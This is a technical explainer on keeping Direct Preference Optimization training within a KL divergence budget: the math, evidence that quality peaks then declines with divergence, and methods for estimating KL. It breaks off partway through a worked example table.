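# Keeping DPO training within a divergence budget: the practical controls and the evidence for them

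## DPO, the reference policy and the idea of a divergence budget

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer trains a separate reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the language model during training. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

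During DPO training, a model tends to improve as it moves away from its starting point, then get worse as it moves further. Developers need a way to measure and limit this distance so that they can stop before the decline. The DPO loss does not contain such a limit, although it appears to.

### Preference pairs and the starting model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This probability distribution is called a *policy*, written $\pi(y|x)$. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments the model uses to build text.

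DPO usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which developers have already trained on example answers. A frozen copy of this model serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The training data consist of *preference pairs*: a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the original recipe, the SFT model generates both responses and a person picks the better one. Many developers instead reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from other models. Lambert reports that the chosen responses for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. When the SFT model that generated a dataset's responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference.

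### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y}\pi(y|x)\,\bigl(\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\bigr)$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the policy's log-probability for each response minus the reference's. This difference is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

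Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. KL(policy || reference) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. KL(reference || policy) weights by the reference's probabilities and inverts the ratios, which gives 0.51 nats. The direction also matters in practice, because estimating KL(policy || reference) requires fresh samples from the policy, which standard DPO training never draws.

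Values in practice are much larger than 0.37 because the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, aimed for 8 nats in one set of reinforcement learning runs that produced 24-token continuations. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, trained two models with DPO to write summaries of at most 53 tokens and measured about 45 nats for the smaller model and 69 for the larger.

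### From a penalized reward to the DPO loss

Ziegler and colleagues trained their language models to maximize reward minus a charge for divergence, and this became the standard RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward and beta ($\beta$) is the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, and in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues it was a major reason the text stayed coherent.

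Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from this objective in four steps.

1. The objective has an exact solution. Merging its two terms into one average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution. That divergence reaches zero only when the two coincide, so the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

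where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

2. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive.

3. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in reward matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel.

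4. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices yields the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\right],\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The *margin* $\Delta$ is the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, minus the reference's gap. The *implicit reward* of a response is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so $\beta\Delta$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Each training step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a strength proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

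The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. In an invented example, the reference assigns log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one. The policy starts out equal to the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. After training, the policy assigns −45 and −60. Its gap between the two responses has gone from −2 to 15, so the margin is 17, and with a beta of 0.1 the loss is about 0.17. The chosen response is now roughly 150 times less likely than it was before training.

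The margin is also relative to the reference, so a policy can have a positive margin on a pair and still rank the rejected response first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude from this that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum ranks the chosen response first in every pair. However, the four steps above do not use that condition, and the paper acknowledges that the RLHF optimum can also rank a pair the wrong way. The result is better read as a warning about weak reference models than as a flaw in the derivation. A more serious difference between DPO and RLHF is where the KL penalty applies.

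### A price and a limit

In the RLHF objective, beta is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) likewise describes the coefficient as fixing how much reward justifies a given departure from the starting model. A *divergence budget*, by contrast, is the largest KL divergence from the original reference policy that the developer will accept. The literature uses the term loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF research as studying how to use a "KL budget", a distance from the initial model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applies the phrase to a set of beta values. But beta is only a setting, so a developer still has to measure a run's *realized divergence*.

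In theory, a penalty on divergence can be equivalent to a hard limit on it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalized objective is the Lagrangian form of a problem with a hard limit, given a suitable multiplier, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a different KL constraint. But the penalty coefficient that matches a given limit depends on the rewards. Suppose there are two responses, a uniform reference policy and a penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.5. If one response earns 1 unit of reward more than the other, the optimal policy is about (0.88, 0.12), with a divergence of 0.33 nats. If the gap is 2 units and beta stays the same, the optimal policy is about (0.98, 0.02) and the divergence nearly doubles to 0.60 nats.

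Ziegler and colleagues found that even on the same task, runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore adjusted beta to keep the KL near a target, raising it whenever the measured KL was above the target and lowering it whenever the KL was below.

Whether the distance from the reference policy deserves this much attention is debatable. The 2026 Wasserstein paper argues that restricting optimization to a smaller region does not fix a flawed reward, and it cites recent reinforcement learning runs that succeeded without a KL penalty. Those runs concern reasoning, and at least one used rule-based rewards, so they carry over poorly to noisy preference pairs. The paper's first point still holds, because a budget limits the damage from bad preference data but does not correct the data.

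### Why a low loss does not mean a low divergence

Standard DPO neither penalizes nor limits divergence from the reference policy on the outputs that the trained policy produces. The KL term in the RLHF objective is an average over the policy's own samples, whereas the DPO loss contains log-ratios only for $y_w$ and $y_l$, the preferred and rejected responses in the training data.

Lambert writes that beta sets the KL distance explicitly, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. Both statements fit the ideal optimum of step 1, where the implicit reward is correct for every possible response. With even a small error in the implicit reward, the KL divergence can be infinite. Song and colleagues show this with an example of three responses, of which the reference covers only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The policy's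 implicit reward is too low by the same small amount on both, so the margin between them is exactly right. But both probabilities shrink by a common factor, and the missing probability goes to $y_3$. With an error of 0.1 in the implicit reward and a beta of 0.1, that factor is $e^{-1}$, and $y_3$ receives 63% of the policy's probability. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference gives $y_3$ zero probability.

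A real language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite divergence is an artefact of the construction, but large divergences can still occur. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally good and the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a billion, the same error produces a divergence of about 12 nats. RLHF has a safeguard that DPO lacks. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the RLHF optimum cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$.

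The DPO loss can allow a policy to move far from the reference even when the reference covers every response. In a 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three responses and two preference labels, one ranking $y_1$ above $y_2$ and the other ranking them in reverse. The labels push the margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally in opposite directions, so the loss is lowest when the margin is zero. If the reference is uniform, every policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability reaches this minimum, even one that puts most of its probability on $y_3$, which appears in neither label.

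| Policy over ($y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$) | DPO loss per pair | KL from the uniform reference |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the untouched reference | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 nats |
| (0.0005, 0.0005, 0.999) | 0.69 | ≈ 1.09 nats |

All three policies minimize the loss. As the last one approaches (0, 0, 1), its divergence approaches ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for any policy with this reference. A developer who watched only the loss could not tell whether the model had stayed at the reference or moved almost as far from it as possible.

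Contradictory labels do occur in practice. In one comparison in the 2023 DPO paper, human raters agreed with each other only 65% of the time. The problem remains even when labels are consistent. With a single clean preference, the loss has no minimum, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that it approaches its lower bound as the rejected response's probability nears zero, whatever happens to the chosen response's probability.

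The general argument applies to any preference dataset. Suppose a policy's probabilities for all the responses in the data for a given prompt are scaled down by a common factor, and the freed probability is moved to responses that appear in no pair. Every margin stays the same, and so does the loss. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states formally that preference data determine the policy only up to a constant on the responses they cover. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this "likelihood underdetermination" and traces it to a regularizer that the standard DPO loss oversimplifies.

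*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum is unique when every response has some chance of being sampled in a pair. In the three-response example, adding a further pair of contradictory labels on $y_1$ and $y_3$ would make the uniform policy the only minimum. But a finite language dataset cannot realistically cover every response. The model that Ziegler and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows around 10^113 24-token continuations, and they trained on as few as 5,000 comparisons.

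The effect of this freedom on a network has to be measured, because training on one response also shifts the probabilities of others. Song and colleagues construct a case where the shift is useful, in which DPO can lower the probability of both responses in the data and correctly raise that of a better response the data never included. Rafailov and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, found an unhelpful shift in a toy experiment. They trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree, with three possible actions at each step. DPO and two related losses all moved substantial probability onto paths outside the pair, while the probability of the two paths in the pair fell. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that the drift is not limited to large language models.

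### Where the controls act

Since the loss leaves the realized divergence open, developers intervene at several points in a run.

| Control | Where it acts | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | Loss | The multiplier on the margin, constant or adjusted during training |
| Penalty on measured KL | Loss | Adds a KL estimate from the policy's own samples |
| NLL term | Loss | Adds a supervised negative-log-likelihood loss on the chosen response |
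| Target margin | Loss | Swaps in a loss that stops favouring a larger margin beyond a set point |
| Learning rate | Optimizer | The size of each update |
| Reference updates | Reference | Replaces the reference with a more recent copy of the policy |
| Label smoothing | Labels | Treats each preference label as having a small chance of being wrong |
| Data filtering | Data | Removes some of the preference pairs |
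| Early stopping | Choice of checkpoint | Keeps a version of the model saved before the end of training |

Only the penalty on measured KL includes the budgeted divergence directly in the loss. Updating the reference makes the budget harder to track, because the budget is measured from the original reference while the loss compares the policy with a newer one.

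## How output quality changes as the model moves away from the reference

The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues that gave the three-response example above also has the most detailed measurements of how a DPO model's quality rises and then falls with distance from its reference. They trained models with many different settings and plotted each model's quality against its realized divergence.

### The summarization experiments

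The models learned to summarize Reddit posts from TL;DR, a dataset with about 92,000 preference pairs. They came from Pythia, an open family of language models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, each model trained for one epoch, a single pass through the preference pairs. The experiments compared three losses, all of them functions of beta times the margin:

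- DPO uses $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which keeps falling as the margin grows.
- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses $(\beta\Delta-1)^2$, which is lowest when $\beta\Delta$ is exactly 1.
- Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses $\max(0,\,1-\beta\Delta)$, which is zero once $\beta\Delta$ reaches 1.

The grid contains 63 combinations, with seven values of beta for each loss and model size. To score a model, the researchers sampled its summaries for 256 held-out prompts and had GPT-4 choose between each one and the summary in the dataset. They randomised the order of the two summaries because such judges tend to favour one position. They scored each model at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training.

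A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between any two models means little. The pattern across the grid is more convincing. With all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell.

The 1B model reached much higher KL values than the larger models under the same settings, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately and stayed well below theirs. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, while IPO generally reached a lower KL at the same beta, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in win rate. A stopping point alone does not explain IPO's advantage, because SLiC's loss also stops falling, at $\beta\Delta = 1$. Unlike SLiC's loss, IPO's rises again if the margin overshoots.

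The decline often began early. In runs with wide KL budgets, meaning small betas, the 6.9B models scored best after training on only 25% of the data. After that, the KL divergence kept climbing while the win rate fell. At a batch size of 128, 25% of the data is about 180 of the epoch's 720 training steps. The learning rate was warming up for the first 150, so these models peaked after roughly 30 steps at the full rate. The checkpoints were too far apart to locate the peak precisely. The paper also describes the early-peaking runs inconsistently, as having "wider KL budgets" in the main text but a "low KL budget" in an appendix caption on the smaller models. The main text fits the other results better.

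An appendix repeats the test with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO and SLiC both showed the same hump-shaped trend, so it is not specific to Pythia or to Reddit summaries. But the model and the dataset changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

### Length, loss and accuracy

The decline may occur because DPO makes responses longer without making them better. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on the 2.8B model by adding a length penalty to the loss. The relationship between KL and win rate changed, but the model still overoptimized, perhaps more than before. After a correction for length, the penalized model had higher win rates than the standard model. It did worse in what the paper calls the "lower KL constraint region", which appears to mean the runs with the weakest constraint.

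The researchers also measured how well the length of a sampled response predicted its log-ratio of policy to reference probability. Length predicted the log-ratio best for the 1B model, and at every model size it predicted better when the KL budget was small. A small budget limits how far a policy moves, but much of that movement may still be towards longer or shorter responses.

A developer could not have detected the decline from either of the usual training metrics, the loss and implicit-reward accuracy. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It had almost no relationship with win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the relationship was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within a single model size. The loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

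Rafailov and colleagues suggest how a model can rank pairs well and still write badly. In their interpretation, the score a model gives each possible next token, multiplied by beta, estimates the total reward that will follow from choosing it. The estimate for one token depends on a weighted combination of the estimates for every token that could come next, including tokens that never appear there in the data. When beta is small, the largest estimate dominates this combination, so a single overestimated token can inflate the scores of the tokens leading up to it. They do not isolate this effect in an experiment.

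A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not a reliable warning either. In these experiments, win rates first improved as that probability fell on held-out data, and got worse only after it had fallen past a certain point.

### A formula for the hump

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier fitted a formula to the same kind of rise and fall in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues found that it also describes their DPO, IPO and SLiC results:

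$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

In the original work, $R$ is the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues use the GPT-4 win rate instead. The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to data, and $b$ is unrelated to the DPO coefficient beta. When $d$ is small, the first term dominates and quality rises. The second term grows faster, so quality eventually falls.

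The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d)=a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log d^*=\frac{a}{b}-1$$

The second derivative is $-b/d$, which is negative for positive $b$, so this point is a maximum. The maximum value is $R(d^*)=b\,d^*$, and it occurs at a KL divergence of $(d^*)^2=e^{2(a/b-1)}$.

As an example, let $R$ be the gain in win rate over the reference policy, in percentage points, with invented constants $a=10$ and $b=4$. Then $\log d^*=1.5$, so $d^*$ is about 4.48. The best KL is about 20 nats, which gives a gain of about 17.9 points. The table shows results at other distances. Its last column is the same for any positive $a$ and $b$, because a policy at $x$ times the best $d$ keeps a share $x(1-\log x)$ of the largest gain.

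| KL relative to the best value | KL in the example (nats) | Gain in win rate (points) | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5.0 | 15.2 | 85% |
| Half | 10.0 | 17.1 | 95% |
| Equal | 20.1 | 17.9 | 100% |
| Double | 40.2 | 16.6 | 92% |
| Four times | 80.3 | 11.0 | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 148.4 | 0 | 0% |

If the formula holds, overshooting the best KL divergence reduces the gain in quality more than undershooting it by the same factor. Half the best divergence gives 95% of the maximum gain, so a developer who is unsure of the best value should set the budget on the low side.

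The flat top also makes the peak hard to find. In the example, halving or doubling the best KL changes the win rate by about 1 point, well within the noise of a 256-prompt evaluation. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 10,000 prompts. A fitted curve helps because it combines the results of many runs, but its estimate of the peak can be off if the curve has the wrong shape.

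The evidence for this exact shape is limited. The formula had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't show that the equation needs a logarithm. The formula and the quadratic in $d$ could differ considerably at divergences higher than the experiments reached.

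### Whether one KL limit could suit every run

Developers probably can't avoid the work of finding the peak by using one limit, such as 20 nats, for every DPO run, because the best KL in the formula depends exponentially on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. If $b$ in the example were 5 instead of 4, the best KL would drop from 20 nats to 7.4. The same number of nats also allows a larger average change per token in a one-line summary than in a long answer.

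Experiments by other groups support this doubt. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models with the IPO loss and measured quality against KL, using a separate preference model as the judge. Their four datasets covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side comparisons of chatbots. On all four, quality rose and then fell as KL increased, so IPO does not reliably prevent the decline, despite its good result on Pythia 6.9B.

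Tang and colleagues also compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of responses, with online training, which samples new responses from the policy as it learns. Online training generally gave better quality at the same KL, and its peak quality was higher on every dataset. Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. Using larger policies did not close the gap. A KL limit suited to one method could therefore stop the other too early or too late.

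*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to replicating the Pythia results. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR for two epochs, using a reward model for both the preference labels and the final judgements. With a beta of 0.01, output quality under DPO and several variants peaked after 30–40% of the data, then declined as KL rose. They fitted the same formula to their results.

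Nguyen and colleagues' own method, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by the ratio of policy to reference probability for both responses, with a limit on extreme values. A pair therefore has less influence as training makes its responses less likely. With a beta of 0.01, the policy levelled off at a $d$ of about 5.5, or 30 nats, without a later decline. With a beta of 0.1, IS-DPO moved the policy further from the reference than the other methods did and still achieved a better win rate.

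Two further comparisons suggest that the relationship between KL and quality varies with the method. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares three approaches on Anthropic-HH at four values of beta: standard DPO, a version that adapts the strength of the KL penalty, and TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. The adaptive version reached a higher peak quality than DPO and had a better trade-off between KL and quality than TR-DPO. *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports only a modest loss of quality as KL increased across four checkpoints of its method. This result is harder to compare with the others because its KL curves were computed on the dataset's chosen and rejected responses, not on samples from the policy.

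There is less evidence for larger models. Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9B parameters for lack of computing power, and nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 replication that plots DPO's win rate against measured KL on a larger model. Two studies of larger models did find that training can go too far, but neither used KL to measure the amount of optimization.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained 7B and 35B versions of Cohere's Command R model with DPO, IPO and a loss similar to SLiC. They plotted quality, as scored by a reward model, against the log-probability of the chosen responses. A curve with one bend had about 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. An extra parameter always improves a fit somewhat, but the training curves also suggest a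 bend. In the 7B runs with DPO and IPO, very large gaps between chosen and rejected responses coincided with falling quality after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the epoch.

The Olmo 3 developers trained 7B and 32B open models with a form of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that performance improved up to an optimum that differed from task to task, and that further tuning was harmful, so the developers tried a range of learning rates and dataset sizes. If the optimum differs between tasks for a single model, even a budget calibrated for that model is a compromise between them. The results do not show how far, in nats, the best versions had diverged from the reference.

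A developer therefore has to calibrate the budget for each combination of model, data and method. The direct way is to train with several values of beta, measure each checkpoint's KL and win rate, and set the budget at or somewhat below the KL where the win rate peaks.

### How the best budget grows with the dataset

A larger preference dataset shows more accurately what people want, so it should support a larger KL budget. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) shows that, in its theoretical model, the best budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

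The derivation rests on four simplifying assumptions.

1. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant.
3. Whoever selects the pairs for comparison does not know the rewards or the future prompts.
4. The starting policy has no information about the rewards.

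Under these assumptions, the average gain in true reward has two upper limits. The first comes from the KL budget $K$. For any positive $t$, the gain cannot exceed $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This limit is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other response. The most a policy can do is pick the best of the relevant responses in the data, and the expected gain from this is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Together the two limits give

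$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Raising $K$ above $\log(1+2pM)$ cannot improve this bound. For a dataset the size of TL;DR, with $p$ set to 1, the threshold is about 12 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues also show that selecting about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair comes close to the bound. For large datasets and budgets, the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. In the TL;DR example, this gain stops rising at about 6 nats instead of 12, so even under the model's assumptions the best budget is uncertain by a factor of about two. The logarithmic growth also holds when the labels contain random Bradley–Terry errors.

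These figures are unsuitable as budgets for real DPO runs. The IS-DPO policy on TL;DR settled at about 30 nats without a decline in quality, well above the 12 nats in the example. One likely reason is the assumption that rewards are independent, which means that learning one summary is good provides no information about a similar one. Neural networks do generalize between similar responses, so the same number of comparisons can support a larger move from the reference. The bound also levels off where the measured curves fall, so it can't be used to estimate how much an excessive budget would reduce quality.

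To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6B to 4B parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the 70B model. For each test prompt, they sampled up to 8,192 responses and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, which gives a nominal KL of at most 8 nats. The highest true reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the 0.6B model with error-free labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. When the labels contained errors, $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$.

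The results held for larger reward models and for a second procedure that reweighted the sampled responses, even though the true rewards did not follow a normal distribution. However, the fits describe only how high quality can rise with a given amount of data, not the KL at which it peaks, so the proposed rule for the budget remains untested. The experiments also used explicit reward models and never trained a policy, with DPO or otherwise. A developer who collects ten times as many preference pairs can expect the best budget to grow slightly, but still has to measure where the new peak is.

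## Measuring how far a DPO run has moved

The common DPO trainers do not log the KL divergence from the reference, so a developer with a divergence budget has to measure it separately. The basic method is to sample responses from the policy and average their log-ratios between the policy and the reference. But small changes to the sampling produce a number that looks like a KL divergence but measures something else.

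### The procedure

1. Choose a set of prompts that do not appear in the training data, and use the same set at every checkpoint. The prompts should resemble the ones the model will meet in use.
2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the current policy at temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged. Let each response run until the model produces its end-of-text token.
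3. Compute the log-probability of each response under the policy and under a frozen copy of the original reference. Include the end-of-text token, and use the same code and numerical precision for both models.
4. Subtract the reference's log-probability from the policy's to get the log-ratio. Average the log-ratios for each prompt, then average across prompts.
5. Report a confidence interval.

If $\bar d_i$ is the average log-ratio for prompt $i$, the estimate from $n$ prompts and its standard error are

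$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar d_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ prompt averages. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

The calculation uses prompt averages because responses to the same prompt tend to have similar log-ratios. Suppose log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats between prompts and 15 nats within a prompt. With 256 prompts and 8 responses to each, the interval is about ±1.4 nats. Treating all 2,048 responses as independent would give ±0.8 nats, which is too narrow. A developer could reach ±0.8 nats with 2,048 different prompts and one response to each, so adding prompts is more useful than adding responses per prompt.

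The procedure is worth running once before training starts, when the policy and the reference are the same model and every log-ratio should be zero. A nonzero value suggests a bug, such as a different prompt template for each model.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, used a similar protocol, sampling 8 responses to each of the first 256 validation prompts and reporting results per response and per token. The paper does not state the sampling temperature. Its error bars show the spread between training runs with different random seeds, not the uncertainty in one run's KL.

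### Choices that change the quantity measured

If the responses come from some distribution $\mu$ other than the policy, the average log-ratio converges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

This equals KL(policy || reference) when $\mu$ is the policy, because the second term is then zero. Otherwise it measures how much closer $\mu$ is to the policy than to the reference, and it can be negative.

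**Temperature.** Many developers sample at a temperature below 1 to get more predictable text. In the earlier two-response example, the reference gives each response a probability of 0.5, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes the policy's probabilities to about 0.99 and 0.01, and the average log-ratio rises to 0.56. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, distorts the average in a similar way. A developer who wants the divergence of the model as users will sample it can also apply the temperature when scoring. In this example that gives 0.63 nats, which is a valid KL divergence for the temperature-adjusted policy rather than the original one.

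The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token position, none of which can be negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a length-limited estimator that sums only the first $N$ positions. It correctly measures the divergence over those $N$ tokens, which is at most the full divergence. If DPO makes responses longer, a fixed truncation limit leaves out a growing share of the movement. Discarding responses that exceed the limit is worse, because the remaining sample contains only the policy's shorter answers.

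**Responses from the dataset** take little extra compute to use because the trainer has already scored them, but they usually come from a different model or an earlier version of the policy. The AlphaDPO curves described earlier have this limitation.

**Responses from an earlier checkpoint.** Amini and colleagues show how to correct for using older responses by weighting each log-ratio by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older policy's. The correction is exact on average, but the weights can become extreme. If the current policy's log-probability is 0.02 nats higher on every token, the weight on a 300-token response is $e^{6}$, or about 400. Fresh samples are safer unless the checkpoints are very close.

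### Three estimators

The average log-ratio is the simplest estimator of KL divergence. For $M$ responses sampled from the policy, it is

$$\hat K_{\text{plain}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\pi(y_m|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m|x)}$$

The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by $M$. It can be negative, even though the true KL divergence cannot, because a sample may contain many responses that are more likely under the reference than under the policy.

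Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes a way to reduce the noise. With $r_m=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m|x)/\pi(y_m|x)$, the estimator is

$$\hat K_{\text{Schulman}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(r_m-1-\log r_m\right)$$

The term $-\log r_m$ is the plain log-ratio. The average of $r$ over the policy's responses is 1, so adding $r_m-1$ leaves the expected value unchanged. Since $\log r$ never exceeds $r-1$, the sum $r_m-1-\log r_m$ is never negative. When $r_m$ is large, $-\log r_m$ is very negative and $r_m-1$ is large and positive, so the two partly cancel.

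Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that removes the randomness in the choice of each token:

$$\hat K_{\text{position}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi(v|x,y_{m,<t})\log\frac{\pi(v|x,y_{m,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v|x,y_{m,<t})}$$

Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary and $y_{m,<t}$ is the part of response $m$ before position $t$. At each position, this estimator uses the exact average of the log-ratio over every token the policy could have sampled, while the plain estimator uses only the log-ratio of the token it did sample. Replacing a random quantity with its average given what has already happened is called Rao–Blackwellization. It keeps the estimate unbiased and can never increase its variance.

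A two-token example shows the difference. The vocabulary is A and B, and the reference always gives each token a probability of 0.5. The policy gives A a probability of 0.9 as the first token. After A, it gives A a probability of 0.6. After B, it matches the reference. The true KL divergence is 0.386 nats.

| Sampled response | Probability under the policy | Plain | Schulman | Per-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
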